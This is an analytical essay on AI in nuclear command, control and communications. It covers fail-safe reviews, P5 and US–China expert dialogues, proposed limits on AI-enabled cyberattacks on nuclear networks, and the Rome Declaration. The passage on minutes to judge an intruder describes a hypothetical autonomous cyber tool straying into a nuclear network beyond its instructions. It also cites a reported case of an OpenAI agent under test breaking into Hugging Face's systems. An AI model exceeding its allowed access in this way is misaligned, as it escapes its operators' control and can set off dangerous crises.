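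AI is hard to review this way because it is not always obvious what failing safely would mean. Suppose a neural network searches satellite data for missile launches. If the network crashes, a display that defaults to "no attack" could hide a real one, while a default of "attack" could start a war. A better design would tell officers that the network had failed and direct them to the radars, but that works only when the software can detect its own failure. A network that mistakes sunlight on high clouds for a missile may report a launch with high confidence, which would not trigger the backup. Reviewers would have to search for such errors in advance.

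Fail-safe reviews would also have to consider deliberate interference. In its 2024 self-assessment framework, the European Leadership Network asks governments how thoroughly their reviews examine cyberattacks on new technologies in NC3, and what tools they use to simulate those attacks.

None of this requires a treaty. A state that makes an accidental launch less likely is safer even if its rival does nothing, so it has no need to negotiate or inspect. If it were giving up missiles, it would want proof that its rival had done the same, because otherwise it might end up weaker. The case for acting alone is the campaign's best argument. It holds for a lock or a backup sensor but is weaker for safeguards that reduce military capability. Taking missiles off high alert, for example, gives leaders more time but could leave the missiles easier to destroy, so a government considering that step would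 care very much what its rival was doing.

### Two reviews in Washington

Nunn was involved in both American reviews. As a senator, he urged the George H. W. Bush administration to set up the first. An independent commission led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, carried it out between 1990 and 1992. The commission had to check that nobody could use a nuclear weapon without authority and that an authorised order would be carried out quickly and reliably. It made more than 50 recommendations, according to Andreasen.

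Most of the recommendations are still secret, as participants noted in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026). Berghofer finds evidence of at least one concrete result, the coded control devices that the US Navy added to its submarines' Trident missiles in the late 1990s. The whole process took years and continued under a second president, so the problems a review finds may remain after the review ends.

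In March 2020 Nunn proposed that all nuclear-armed states conduct such reviews, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. He and Moniz then made the case in *Foreign Affairs* and the *Washington Post*. In December 2021 Congress ordered the defence secretary to arrange a new independent review, modelled on the first. The timing suggests that the campaign helped. Few unofficial proposals become law in under two years, but Nunn had advantages that most outsiders lack. He had once chaired the Senate committee that writes the annual defence law, and he was asking Congress to repeat something the government had already done.

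Congress justified the new review by citing threats that had emerged in cyberspace, outer space and information warfare, but did not list AI. The Biden administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy did include the systems that detect and assess attacks in the new review's scope. AI may matter most in those systems, but it is not publicly known how closely the reviewers examined AI.

The reviewers finished in 2024, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office. According to Berghofer, the Trump administration had made no public statement about the review or any plans to act on it as of October 2025. She assumed that nobody had yet briefed Congress on the results. NTI was still planning that month to press the US government to implement the findings. Americans were therefore recommending a process to other countries but could not show what it had achieved at home since the 1990s.

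### London, Paris and Beijing

NTI and the two regional networks have held workshops on fail-safe reviews with partners in Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan. The European Leadership Network also set out in 2024 to persuade Russian officials and experts, but the campaign's list of workshops includes none in Russia. The United States is the only state known to have had an independent review of its whole nuclear system.

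The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), a summary of talks in London in October 2024, gives British officials' reasons for rejecting a fail-safe review. Britain has only one nuclear weapon system, its submarines, and a defence ministry unit continuously checks it for weaknesses. The United States also examines British arrangements every year under a 1958 agreement. The officials conceded that outsiders could in theory assess the existing reviewers, but thought this might duplicate work.

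Their argument is reasonable, since a permanent unit may notice a new danger sooner than a commission that meets once in 30 years. But outsiders have little way to check it. The fullest public account of the British unit appears to be a 2016 blog post by John Gower, a retired admiral who used to oversee it. At the time of the London talks, ministers could not discuss the review process even with Parliament. The American check is not fully independent either, because British submarines carry American-made missiles.

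France is more open, although its officials tend to avoid the word "fail-safe" because they consider their arrangements unique. French law sets out a system of government control that separates the people responsible for the weapons' security from those who would carry out a launch order. The government reports to parliament on this system and updated the rules in 2024 to deal with new threats to the information systems that nuclear deterrence relies on.

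In China, the Grandview Institution hosted workshops in October 2024 and October 2025. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Advances Global Nuclear Fail-Safe in Beijing* (2025), the American delegation to the second included Moniz, Nunn and James Ellis, a retired admiral who had led STRATCOM. The delegation also met Chinese foreign ministry officials. Workshop participants thought future talks could address how AI, cyberattacks and space systems might make nuclear forces vulnerable to accidents and unauthorised use. They agreed to keep promoting a Chinese review, which suggests that they knew of none under way.

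They also discussed holding a workshop in 2026 or 2027 for experts from all five recognised nuclear powers, which would bring Russians back into the discussion. For nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they proposed that whichever side had the closer relationship with a state should lead the talks with it. This makes sense because Chinese experts may be listened to where Americans would not be. But the talks would have to avoid appearing to recognise those states as nuclear powers.

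"Fail-safe" does not translate easily into Chinese or Russian, so Berghofer suggests that the P5 begin by writing a glossary. The glossary matters because an engineer may take the term to mean only that a broken weapon will not explode, whereas Andreasen includes the president's authority to launch.

### What a secret review is worth

If a government conducts a fail-safe review in secret and then announces that its nuclear systems are safe, its rivals have little reason to believe it. They cannot tell how thorough the review was or whether anyone acted on its recommendations. The campaigners for these reviews accept this to some extent, since they do not require any state to publish anything.

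The objection mostly does not apply to preventing accidents. A coded lock on a missile works whether or not Russia knows about it, and Russia is also safer if an American submarine crew cannot launch without authority. Secrecy matters more when the danger comes from what rivals believe about each other. A classified report cannot reassure a Chinese planner who fears that American software will misread an exercise as an attack, so he may keep his own forces on higher alert.

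Berghofer argues that governments can reveal more without giving away secrets. For example, an enemy could not defeat French weapons just by knowing that separate people guard and launch them. It is harder to be open about an AI model's weaknesses, but Washington could still disclose who its reviewers were, whether they examined AI in early warning, and how many of their recommendations it has carried out. A rival might not believe these disclosures, but American legislators could check them in a classified session, which would make it harder for the Pentagon to commission a review and then ignore it.

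The reviewers' independence also matters. On both occasions the American reviewers had access to classified information but did not belong to the organisations that run the nuclear forces, so they had less reason to protect earlier decisions. China or Russia could hold a review without independent reviewers and still call it fail-safe. In London, British officials had a related worry and were open to discussing the subject among the P5 only if no state used it for misdirection.

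A review may also leave out dangers that involve neither an accident nor a breach of authority, such as software that makes a rival's submarines easier to find.

### Five powers and their differences over AI

Russian experts remained part of the Normandy P5 Initiative, which brought together non-governmental experts from all five recognised nuclear powers. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, ran it with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation. The initiative takes its name from a peace manifesto that Nobel laureates and other thinkers issued in 2019 through Normandy for Peace, a programme of the French region. The Future of Life Institute, which also paid for FAS's roundtables in Washington, was among the main funders.

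The initiative covered nuclear risks in general until December 2023, when the experts spent one session in Geneva on AI in NC3. The conveners found the discussion so useful that they devoted 2024 to the subject, with an online meeting in June and a roundtable in Geneva in December. They wrote the summaries themselves and stated that these were not consensus documents, so a recommendation in them does not prove that the Russian or Chinese participants supported it.

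The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), a summary of the June meeting, gives several reasons why the five governments were reluctant to discuss AI in nuclear command. Some wanted to protect secrets or a competitive advantage, some thought the technology was too immature to matter, and some denied that there was any risk. The experts shared the familiar worries about decision time and AI-written briefings. They also thought that not knowing what rivals were building was raising tensions, but that governments had little incentive to publish more.

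The June summary leaves open whether AI in nuclear command can be discussed separately from cyber security and space. Many participants thought it could not, but the conveners thought the five powers could jointly promise to keep people responsible for nuclear decisions if they treated the issue separately. Both positions are defensible. A cyberattack on a satellite can corrupt the data that an AI model uses, but a government that insisted on settling cyber and space issues first could delay even a one-sentence promise. Rand had warned about this kind of linkage.

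The conveners published two accounts of the December meeting, which differ on the most important technical question, whether neural networks should be used at all. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) lists keeping neural networks out of all military systems, especially nuclear ones, among the experts' main observations. Rules-based software could support decisions if leaders had other sources to compare it with. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) says that probabilistic AI, a term that would normally include neural networks, may help detect threats and support decisions as long as there is a second source.

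A ban on military neural networks would go much further than Saltini's pause, which applied only to NC3. It would probably rule out software that already helps analysts sort satellite images. The Geneva summary justifies the ban partly by describing neural networks as non-deterministic, but a trained network with fixed parameters can be built to always give the same answer to the same input. The other justification, that neural networks are unpredictable, is stronger because they can fail outside their training data.

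The Mumbai group's version is less permissive than it looks because it also requires AI decisions to be explainable to the people who use them. Large neural networks would have difficulty meeting that condition, so a strict reading would bring back much of the ban.

The two accounts also differ on transparency about AI. The Geneva centre called it critical and wanted the five powers to discuss how they were integrating AI into their nuclear systems. The Strategic Foresight Group considered it ideal but hard to achieve, because it would require verification that did not seem practical in the short term. Both organisations favour voluntary national measures, and the Geneva summary lists fail-safe reviews in all five countries among them.

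### A declaration for the Security Council

The Strategic Foresight Group and the Future of Life Institute turned the discussions into a proposal, the institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025). They wanted the P5 to declare jointly that people would remain responsible for nuclear decisions and for the systems used in decision support and communications. The declaration would follow up the five leaders' January 2022 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

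They offered two ways to reach this goal. Officials could add AI to the existing P5 talks on nuclear risk, which did not cover it, and work towards a declaration. Or the leaders could issue a short statement first and tell their governments to negotiate the details afterwards. The second route looks more realistic, because Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed on a brief statement about human control in November 2024 without settling what it meant in practice. But it leaves the hardest work, negotiating the details, until after the leaders have received credit for the statement.

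The UN Security Council could then endorse the declaration. Each of the five has a veto, so the Council could not make a reluctant one sign. Its endorsement would mainly give the declaration more weight and let the five present it to other countries. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan might not welcome a rule they had no part in writing, and the two organisations wanted to extend the framework to them only later.

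The proposal rests on an optimistic reading of the governments' positions. Its backers thought all five should be able to agree on a declaration because they had already made similar statements, alone or in small groups. But SIPRI's researchers had found no clear Russian position as late as October 2025, and China's promise covered only the launch decision itself. A declaration that all five could sign in 2025 would probably have been shorter than the one the framework describes.

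The rest of the framework is even more ambitious. The five governments would promise not to poison each other's data or attack each other's command networks, and would physically separate launch commands from warning and decision-support systems. They would eventually create an intergovernmental agency to recommend standards for AI in NC3. A promise not to poison data would be valuable, but the victim might not discover the tampering, let alone prove who was responsible. The framework lists ten obstacles to agreement, including that the five governments are unclear, even internally, about how they might use AI in nuclear command. This makes it hard for their diplomats to say what they would give up.

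The December 2024 meeting concluded this series of roundtables. Neither the series nor the Euro-Atlantic group produced a text on AI by American and Russian experts alone. A separate bilateral channel may have produced one, especially in private, but the documents from these two processes do not mention such a channel. The Euro-Atlantic group asked Washington and Moscow to resume talks on strategic stability in general while it still had a senior Russian among its leaders, but he had left by the time it addressed AI.

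## The US–China expert dialogue

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have brought American and Chinese experts together to discuss AI and national security. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* For most of that time, the two teams tried to understand each other's thinking rather than write rules. In September 2026, however, one American and one Chinese member proposed limits on what AI may do to the other country's nuclear command system, a danger that a promise to keep people in charge of launches does not cover.

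### Memos, war games and a glossary

Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue, described its origins in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a webinar with members of both teams. By 2018 people in Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race, but the two governments had little contact on the subject. Meserole and his colleagues thought rules on AI might begin between two superpowers and then spread, as they believed rules on nuclear proliferation had. Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister around the time of a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, and the first round followed in October.

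Two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the talks. The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest founded Minderoo. The teams met in neutral countries, or online during the pandemic. Colin Kahl, who ran the Pentagon's policy office under Joe Biden, was leading the American team by 2025. The Chinese side draws on a pool of more than 20 experts, including some who don't attend the meetings. For the first few years the members published nothing about the dialogue, which Meserole thinks helped them speak freely.

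Early on, each team wrote memos explaining how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole considers these memos among the most useful results of the dialogue. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts don't understand the failures and will field unsafe systems anyway, they have a reason to cut corners on safety themselves, and the same is true in reverse. A competent memo from the other side weakens that reason, although it doesn't show that the other side's military has read it.

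The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war gaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. Some of the first scenarios involved AI and nuclear weapons. Once the teams could meet in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist who took part, remembered almost everyone insisting on a human in the loop. When asked for the most dangerous scenarios, the two teams proposed different ones. Schneider found this revealing but did not say how the scenarios differed.

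The dialogue's best-known product is a glossary published in August 2024. The members had found that they used the same words to mean different things. Each team compiled its own definitions rather than trying to agree on common ones, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* contains the American half. The first six entries included autonomous weapons systems and human-machine interaction, according to Brookings' April 2024 article *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Negotiators can use the two lists to identify terms the two sides define differently, but the lists don't resolve those differences.

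By that April the teams agreed that people must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the same principle. Kahl has mentioned this with pride. The dialogue may well have helped, particularly on the Chinese side, but the United States had already made a broader promise in 2022.

### Who may attack a nuclear network

Experts worried about cyberattacks on nuclear command before they worried about AI. An attacker inside the network might cut a leader off from his forces or show him a false warning, so a leader who discovers an intruder may feel pressure to act while he still can. In 2021 the Carnegie Endowment and a Shanghai institute published a joint report on this risk. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, a brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Jiang (2026) notes that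 the report's points did not become part of US–China policy.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai also wrote the Chinese perspective in *Advancing human control of military AI*, and Melanie Sisson of Brookings wrote the American one. Brookings published the paper in September 2026, about two weeks before Xi was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington. The two perspectives are separate, so their proposals are not a joint text.

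*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes proposals by Sisson and Jiang. Sisson would let only people initiate an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use by itself or to attack nuclear command systems autonomously, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare networks. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

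Members of the dialogue had made related proposals before. In November 2025 Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published a model of how AI could cause a crisis, with replies from three other members. Kahl suggested in his reply that the two countries pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3 at all. In his May 2026 brief, Jiang suggested that they promise not to attack the AI systems *inside* each other's NC3, including by poisoning their data. These rules sound alike but would forbid different things:

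| Proposal | An AI tool attacks NC3 on its own | A person orders an AI-enabled attack | A person orders an attack without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahl, November 2025 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Jiang, May 2026 | Forbidden if it targets AI systems | Forbidden if it targets AI systems | Forbidden if it targets AI systems |
| Sisson, September 2026 | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
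| Jiang, September 2026 | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |

Kahl's pledge is the strictest on AI-enabled attacks, and it would become stricter as hackers come to rely on AI for most of their work, because a ban on AI-enabled interference would then cover nearly all cyber interference. That would be a large concession for the United States, which, according to Jiang, has for years pursued a "left-of-launch" strategy that aims to disable enemy missiles before they take off, partly through cyberattacks on command systems. Sisson's rule would leave the Pentagon that option as long as a person gave the order, so it is probably easier for Washington to accept. It would do less to reassure Beijing, since a Chinese leader has at least as much to fear from a deliberate attack as from an accidental one.

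Most of these rules leave a gap for espionage, because a ban on attacks might not cover an intruder who has so far only read messages. Reading messages requires much the same access as blocking them, and the victim can't easily tell which the intruder intends.

### Minutes to judge an intruder

Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Initiation can be a technical fault or a government's decision to use AI in a provocative way. The rival observes the action and its effects, and may have to respond without knowing how the crisis began.

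Suppose the navies of two nuclear-armed countries are in a standoff. One country's cyber command releases an autonomous tool to map the other's air defence network, with instructions to stay out of nuclear systems. But the air defences share a communications hub with some missile brigades. The tool finds a valid password, passes through the hub and enters the nuclear network, and its operators don't notice.

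The second country's defensive software detects an intruder and automatically shuts the hub down. Two missile brigades lose contact with headquarters. Officers now have to tell their leader what is happening, but the same evidence fits several explanations. The tool may have malfunctioned, been hijacked by a third party, or been sent to spy. The enemy may also be disabling the command system before a nuclear strike, in which case missiles could land within half an hour. Investigators often need weeks to establish who was behind a cyberattack.

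The leader could wait, reconnect the brigades at the risk of letting the intruder back in, or order his mobile launchers to leave their bases so that they would survive an attack. Moving the launchers is defensive, but the first country's satellites would detect it, and its commanders, who don't know about the intrusion, would have no innocent explanation for it.

Some evidence suggests that tools do exceed their limits in this way. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, cites the incident in which an OpenAI agent under test reportedly got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was a civilian network, and a military would presumably supervise its tools more closely, but a tool built to break into defended networks would be harder to contain.

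To follow Sisson's rule, the first country would have needed a tool that stopped at the edge of the nuclear network and requested permission to continue. The tool can stop only at a boundary it recognises. Jiang concedes that command nodes may be scattered and may also serve civilian or conventional military purposes, and he wants the two countries to explore how to distinguish nuclear command nodes from other systems. The second country could provide a list of forbidden addresses, but the first could use it to choose targets. The first country could instead limit its tool to a short list of permitted networks without the second's help, but this would make the tool less useful and would still fail if a permitted network contained a shared hub.

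A rule that succeeded in preventing accidental intrusions would also make the remaining ones more likely to be deliberate. Suppose that without the rule nine in ten intrusions would be accidents, and that the rule prevents 90 percent of the accidents but no deliberate attacks. Out of every ten intrusions, about two would remain, roughly one of each kind. Crises would be much rarer, but a leader who faced one would have to put the chance of a deliberate attack at slightly over half, up from a tenth. Kahl's broader pledge would have less of this side effect if it also discouraged deliberate attacks.

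Jiang's hotline is for the minutes after the discovery. One government could tell the other that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating. Here, though, the first country doesn't know that anything has gone wrong, so the second would have to call and admit to an enemy, in the middle of a standoff, that someone had entered its nuclear network and that two of its brigades were out of contact. The first country would reply that the intrusion was an accident, but an attacker would say the same. The first country could be more convincing if it switched the tool off while the other side watched, or explained how to find and remove it, but either step would lose it the tool.

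China may not answer a hotline call either. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023. The Reuters report quotes her as saying that no Chinese official wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days. A new line would have the same problem unless China's leaders authorised someone in advance to answer it.

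Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua center, proposes starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies of both governments. Technical staff could perhaps exchange facts about a fault without speaking for their leaders. That might be faster, but Freeman also says that the hierarchy discourages junior Chinese officers from taking any initiative with Americans. Kahl adds that the two governments should agree on how to verify voices and texts on any hotline, because an AI-generated call could make a crisis worse.

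### Sun Chenghao's case against a total ban

Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua member of the dialogue, considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026), he also argues that both countries should consider the benefits of AI in NC3. He doesn't specify these benefits, but Jiang mentions faster reactions, a clearer picture of events and systems that survive damage better. Sun proposes two ways to build on the promise of human control.

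He would first widen it. China and the United States could persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, take it to the United Nations, and later extend it to other weapons that work as strategic deterrents. Adding countries may achieve less than it seems, because if all five signed the Chinese version, which covers only the decision itself, the common standard would be lower than the one Britain and France have already set themselves.

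Sun also proposes making the promise more specific. Experts would break nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps, from deployment to decision, and identify the risks in each. The two governments could then agree on red lines. This is the more valuable half of his plan, and it resembles the second tier that SIPRI's researchers proposed in 2025. Neither Sun nor the SIPRI researchers have published a red line for a particular step.

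Sun's November 2025 reply to Sisson suggests where he might draw a line. He wrote that nuclear command must keep a person in or on the loop, which are quite different standards. He thought some surveillance systems could gradually run without constant human control because they don't directly kill anyone. But a leader can get warning of incoming missiles from a surveillance system. Sun does see the danger of hollow supervision, and wrote that in many systems the person does little more than give formal approval.

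Qi Haotian, who wrote the military chapter of the Tsinghua center's June 2026 report, argues that AI is entering nuclear decision-making at many points, in combination with people. He doesn't think the main problem is a machine that controls the launch button, and he thinks the great powers will have to manage whole systems instead of a few AI tools. If he is right, red lines will be difficult to draw because a list of forbidden uses would have to be very long.

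The two countries may want human control for different reasons. Jiang writes that the aim is to stop other people or machines from making unauthorised decisions, and so to secure the national leadership's absolute control. American experts who ask for meaningful control usually worry that a person will defer to a machine. A system could meet Jiang's description and still mislead the leader. But a ruler can easily support his version. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand large decisions to anyone else, citing China's "Chairman Responsibility System" as an example.

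### Different priorities

The American members mostly propose procedures. Kahl suggests that the two militaries classify AI incidents the same way, announce exercises involving drone swarms, and exchange their AI testing methods, though not the code. He calls such steps "no-regrets" measures because a country could take them without being sure its rival was keeping its word.

Like SIPRI's researchers, he doubts that inspectors could verify limits on military AI, and he adds that software for cyberattacks may be in civilian networks as well as military ones. Lu Chuanying has seen this problem in cyberspace, where states agreed on norms of responsible behaviour but could not verify them, and then accused each other of breaking them.

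The Chinese members share this concern about verification but give more attention to nuclear doctrine and the political relationship. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts see a promise not to use nuclear weapons first as a way to address the underlying problem. A country that intends only to retaliate can have a simpler command system and doesn't need to decide in minutes, so it has less use for fast software. Qi also favours such promises, because he fears AI will help the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces.

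The argument is sound only if a country waits for an attack to land before retaliating. A country can promise not to strike first and still plan to retaliate before the enemy's warheads land, which brings back the time pressure. China may be moving towards this launch-on-warning posture, and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, thinks the shift gives China more reason to use AI to process warning data. Chinese experts disagree about the risks of doing so. The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, partly because it has promised to defend its allies with them.

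Jiang also proposes a staged ban on nuclear-armed unmanned platforms. China and the United States would first promise not to deploy them in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. They would then hold talks with other countries and finally seek a treaty. The two countries would have to give up little in the first stage, since neither is known to have such a weapon. Russia, which is developing one called Poseidon, would join only in the later stages.

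The glossary needs an entry for "red line" because Sun and Xiao use the phrase differently. In his reply to Sisson, Sun uses it for military uses of AI that every major power should give up. Xiao, writing in the same publication, uses it for subjects so sensitive that the two countries can't cooperate on them. A red line around NC3 would forbid AI there in Sun's sense, but in Xiao's sense it could mean that the two governments refuse to discuss it.

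Some American specialists doubt that red lines are achievable yet. The July 2026 Brookings article *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warned against treating the new official talks like an arms control negotiation. It rejected a suggestion that the talks define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation, saying this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Sisson and Jiang published their own red lines two months later. The positions are compatible if Sisson and Jiang were writing for a later stage, but Jiang's brief asked both governments to prioritize the AI-nuclear issue now.

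Xiao blames both governments. She writes that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, and that Beijing has not said publicly what it wants from the talks, which lets the Americans shape the agenda. Secrecy adds to the problem. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, found that both countries disclose little about the role of AI in their nuclear command systems.

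Neither government had publicly endorsed the September proposals when Reuters reported on them. China's foreign ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons and missiles, so a Chinese expert knows whom to approach with a proposal. In Washington, responsibility for AI is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, so an office that wants a hotline may have no say over what the military's cyber tools are allowed to attack.

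## Pugwash and the Rome Declaration

The American and Chinese members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue mostly look for limits that leave both countries' nuclear forces as they are. Pugwash, an international movement of scientists, wants states to abolish nuclear weapons and, until then, to seriously consider promising not to use them first. In July 2026 it held a workshop in Rome on AI and nuclear weapons. It then helped organise the assembly of Nobel laureates that issued the Rome Declaration. The declaration calls for a treaty on AI in nuclear command and for states to move away from launch on warning.

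### Scientists from opposing blocs

Pugwash grew out of the manifesto against nuclear war that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955. Two years later, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, hoping to make progress on technical questions while their governments quarrelled. The movement won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Its *Hiroshima Declaration 2025* (2025) still describes its method as "dialogue across divides".

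Pugwash's position on AI has become more urgent. After a conference in Hiroshima in November 2025, Pugwash (2025) called for new norms, and potentially treaties, on AI in nuclear strategy. Its council thought that experts had to agree on what the different uses of AI were before anyone could set specific rules. But *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Pugwash's summary of a meeting of 20 specialists on 13 July 2026, says that states should agree early that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, even if nobody can yet verify that they are complying. The summary does not claim consensus among the participants.

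The workshop's main conclusion was that this rule is not enough. A person in the loop offers little protection if AI selects the information he sees, frames his options or shortens the time he has to think. Suppose a leader receives a one-page briefing that reports twelve incoming missiles and lists three responses. The software has left out a radar station that detected nothing, because it rated the station unreliable. It has also left out the option of waiting, because planners had asked it for military responses. The leader chooses one of the three responses himself, but without the two pieces of information most likely to change his decision.

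Experts usually ask for knowledge, time and authority, and the workshop added access to independent assessments. In the example, somebody would have to report the radar station's data to the leader without passing it through the software. That takes time, and the other conditions do little good if the independent report arrives after the deadline.

Participants also suggested that states could fit interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions are met, and design software so that its failures are visible. They also suggested restricting silent updates, in which a supplier changes software without telling its users. Officers who don't know about an update may be relying on a model that nobody has tested for their job. This matters more as governments depend more on commercial AI companies, which often know little about nuclear weapons.

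### What the laureates signed

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, inspired the assembly, which met from 14 to 16 July, first at the papal estate in Castel Gandolfo and then at Rome's city hall. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people attended, including nuclear researchers, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some reports mention 30 Nobel laureates, but Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) explains that this figure includes organisations that have won the prize.

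Angelus News reported that more than 200 people signed the declaration. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) wrote in *AI for peace* that over a dozen of them were Nobel laureates. The signatories included Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese surgeon. The declaration doesn't bind any government, and the presence of AI company staff doesn't show that their employers accept it.

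The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) briefly addresses nuclear AI, stating that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. This is about as much as Biden and Xi promised in 2024. The document goes further by calling for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that people keep meaningful control.

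They define neither "reckless" nor "meaningful". This is a serious gap because every government will describe its own use of AI as careful. In *Nuclear Weapons and AI*, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a partner in the assembly, makes the simpler demand that all nine nuclear-armed states keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. That rule would prevent arguments about recklessness, but read broadly, it would also forbid the old rules-based warning programs. The workshop's conditions could provide a middle course. For example, a treaty could define integration as reckless if it left a leader without an independent assessment or without time to consider one.

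The declaration is stricter about cyberattacks than Colin Kahl's proposed pledge between Washington and Beijing. The signatories oppose malicious uses of AI against nuclear infrastructure and want states to prevent cyber operations against NC3 in general. This would include attacks without AI, which Kahl's pledge did not cover. They also say nuclear states must conduct fail-safe reviews to make their forces less vulnerable to control or manipulation by AI.

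In a separate passage on disarmament, the signatories call on states to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide, and move away from launch on warning and plans for prompt retaliation. They want states eventually to eliminate nuclear weapons within an agreed period. They also want a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI.

A year earlier, laureates and nuclear experts meeting in Chicago had connected launch postures with AI more directly. The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) asked nuclear-armed states to allow more time to check whether information was reliable, and to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear force. The Rome text doesn't repeat the two-person rule, which would have given the signatories a specific request to make of the United States, where the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

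Copies of the Rome text also differ slightly. In the copy on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' website, the signatories ask nuclear states to "strengthen strategic stability", but the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026), on British Pugwash's website, omits the phrase. The omission fits the declaration's rejection of security based on mutual destruction, since strategic stability as military planners understand it usually depends on each side's ability to destroy the other.

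### More time or better software

The signatories give little argument for their demands on launch postures. Herbert Lin of Stanford University had explained some of the reasoning at Pugwash's Hiroshima conference. There, in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) asked what AI could and could not do for nuclear command.

Even if software could detect a missile launch, brief the president and relay his order instantly, he would have only the missile's flight time, about 30 minutes or less, to respond before it landed. Lin therefore expects AI to bring only marginal benefits in attack warning and in carrying out launch orders faster. A president who intends to wait until after the warheads land has no such deadline and could take hours.

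Extra time also helps with mistakes that engineers did not foresee. In November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Lin argues that AI can't fix such errors, because recognising a training scenario takes knowledge from outside the command system. He may be overstating this, since officers in 1979 checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and software with its own link to those sensors might have done the same. But its designers would have had to think of that check in advance, whereas people with enough time can improvise one.

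Lin also thinks longer timelines may reduce the pressure to use AI at all. A military that expects to have ten minutes to decide wants software that saves two of them, but one that expects to have a day can let analysts do more of the work. A slower posture could therefore limit AI in nuclear command without agreement on what counts as AI.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) raises the possibility that AI in early warning could itself give leaders longer to decide, which would greatly reduce the risk of unintended escalation. The Rome workshop's answer was that people might spend the minutes gained checking the software's results. How much time would be left would have to be tested, and it probably depends on the tool. A program that routes messages around a broken link needs less checking than one that judges whether an attack is real.

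The stronger objection to relying on time is that waiting is safe only if enough weapons, and someone with authority to use them, would survive a first strike. The workshop's participants shared SIPRI's worry that AI-enabled surveillance could threaten that survival. A slower posture therefore reduces the danger from a state's own faulty software, but a rival's surveillance could still make waiting unsafe.

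Lin suggests extending decision time indirectly, by limiting other weapons. He mentions bans on anti-satellite weapons, on weapons that strike the ground from space, and on submarine-launched missiles flown on depressed trajectories. These missiles take a lower, faster path, so they give less warning. Other countries could monitor flight tests of these missiles much more easily than they could inspect software.

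### Kimball's prohibitions

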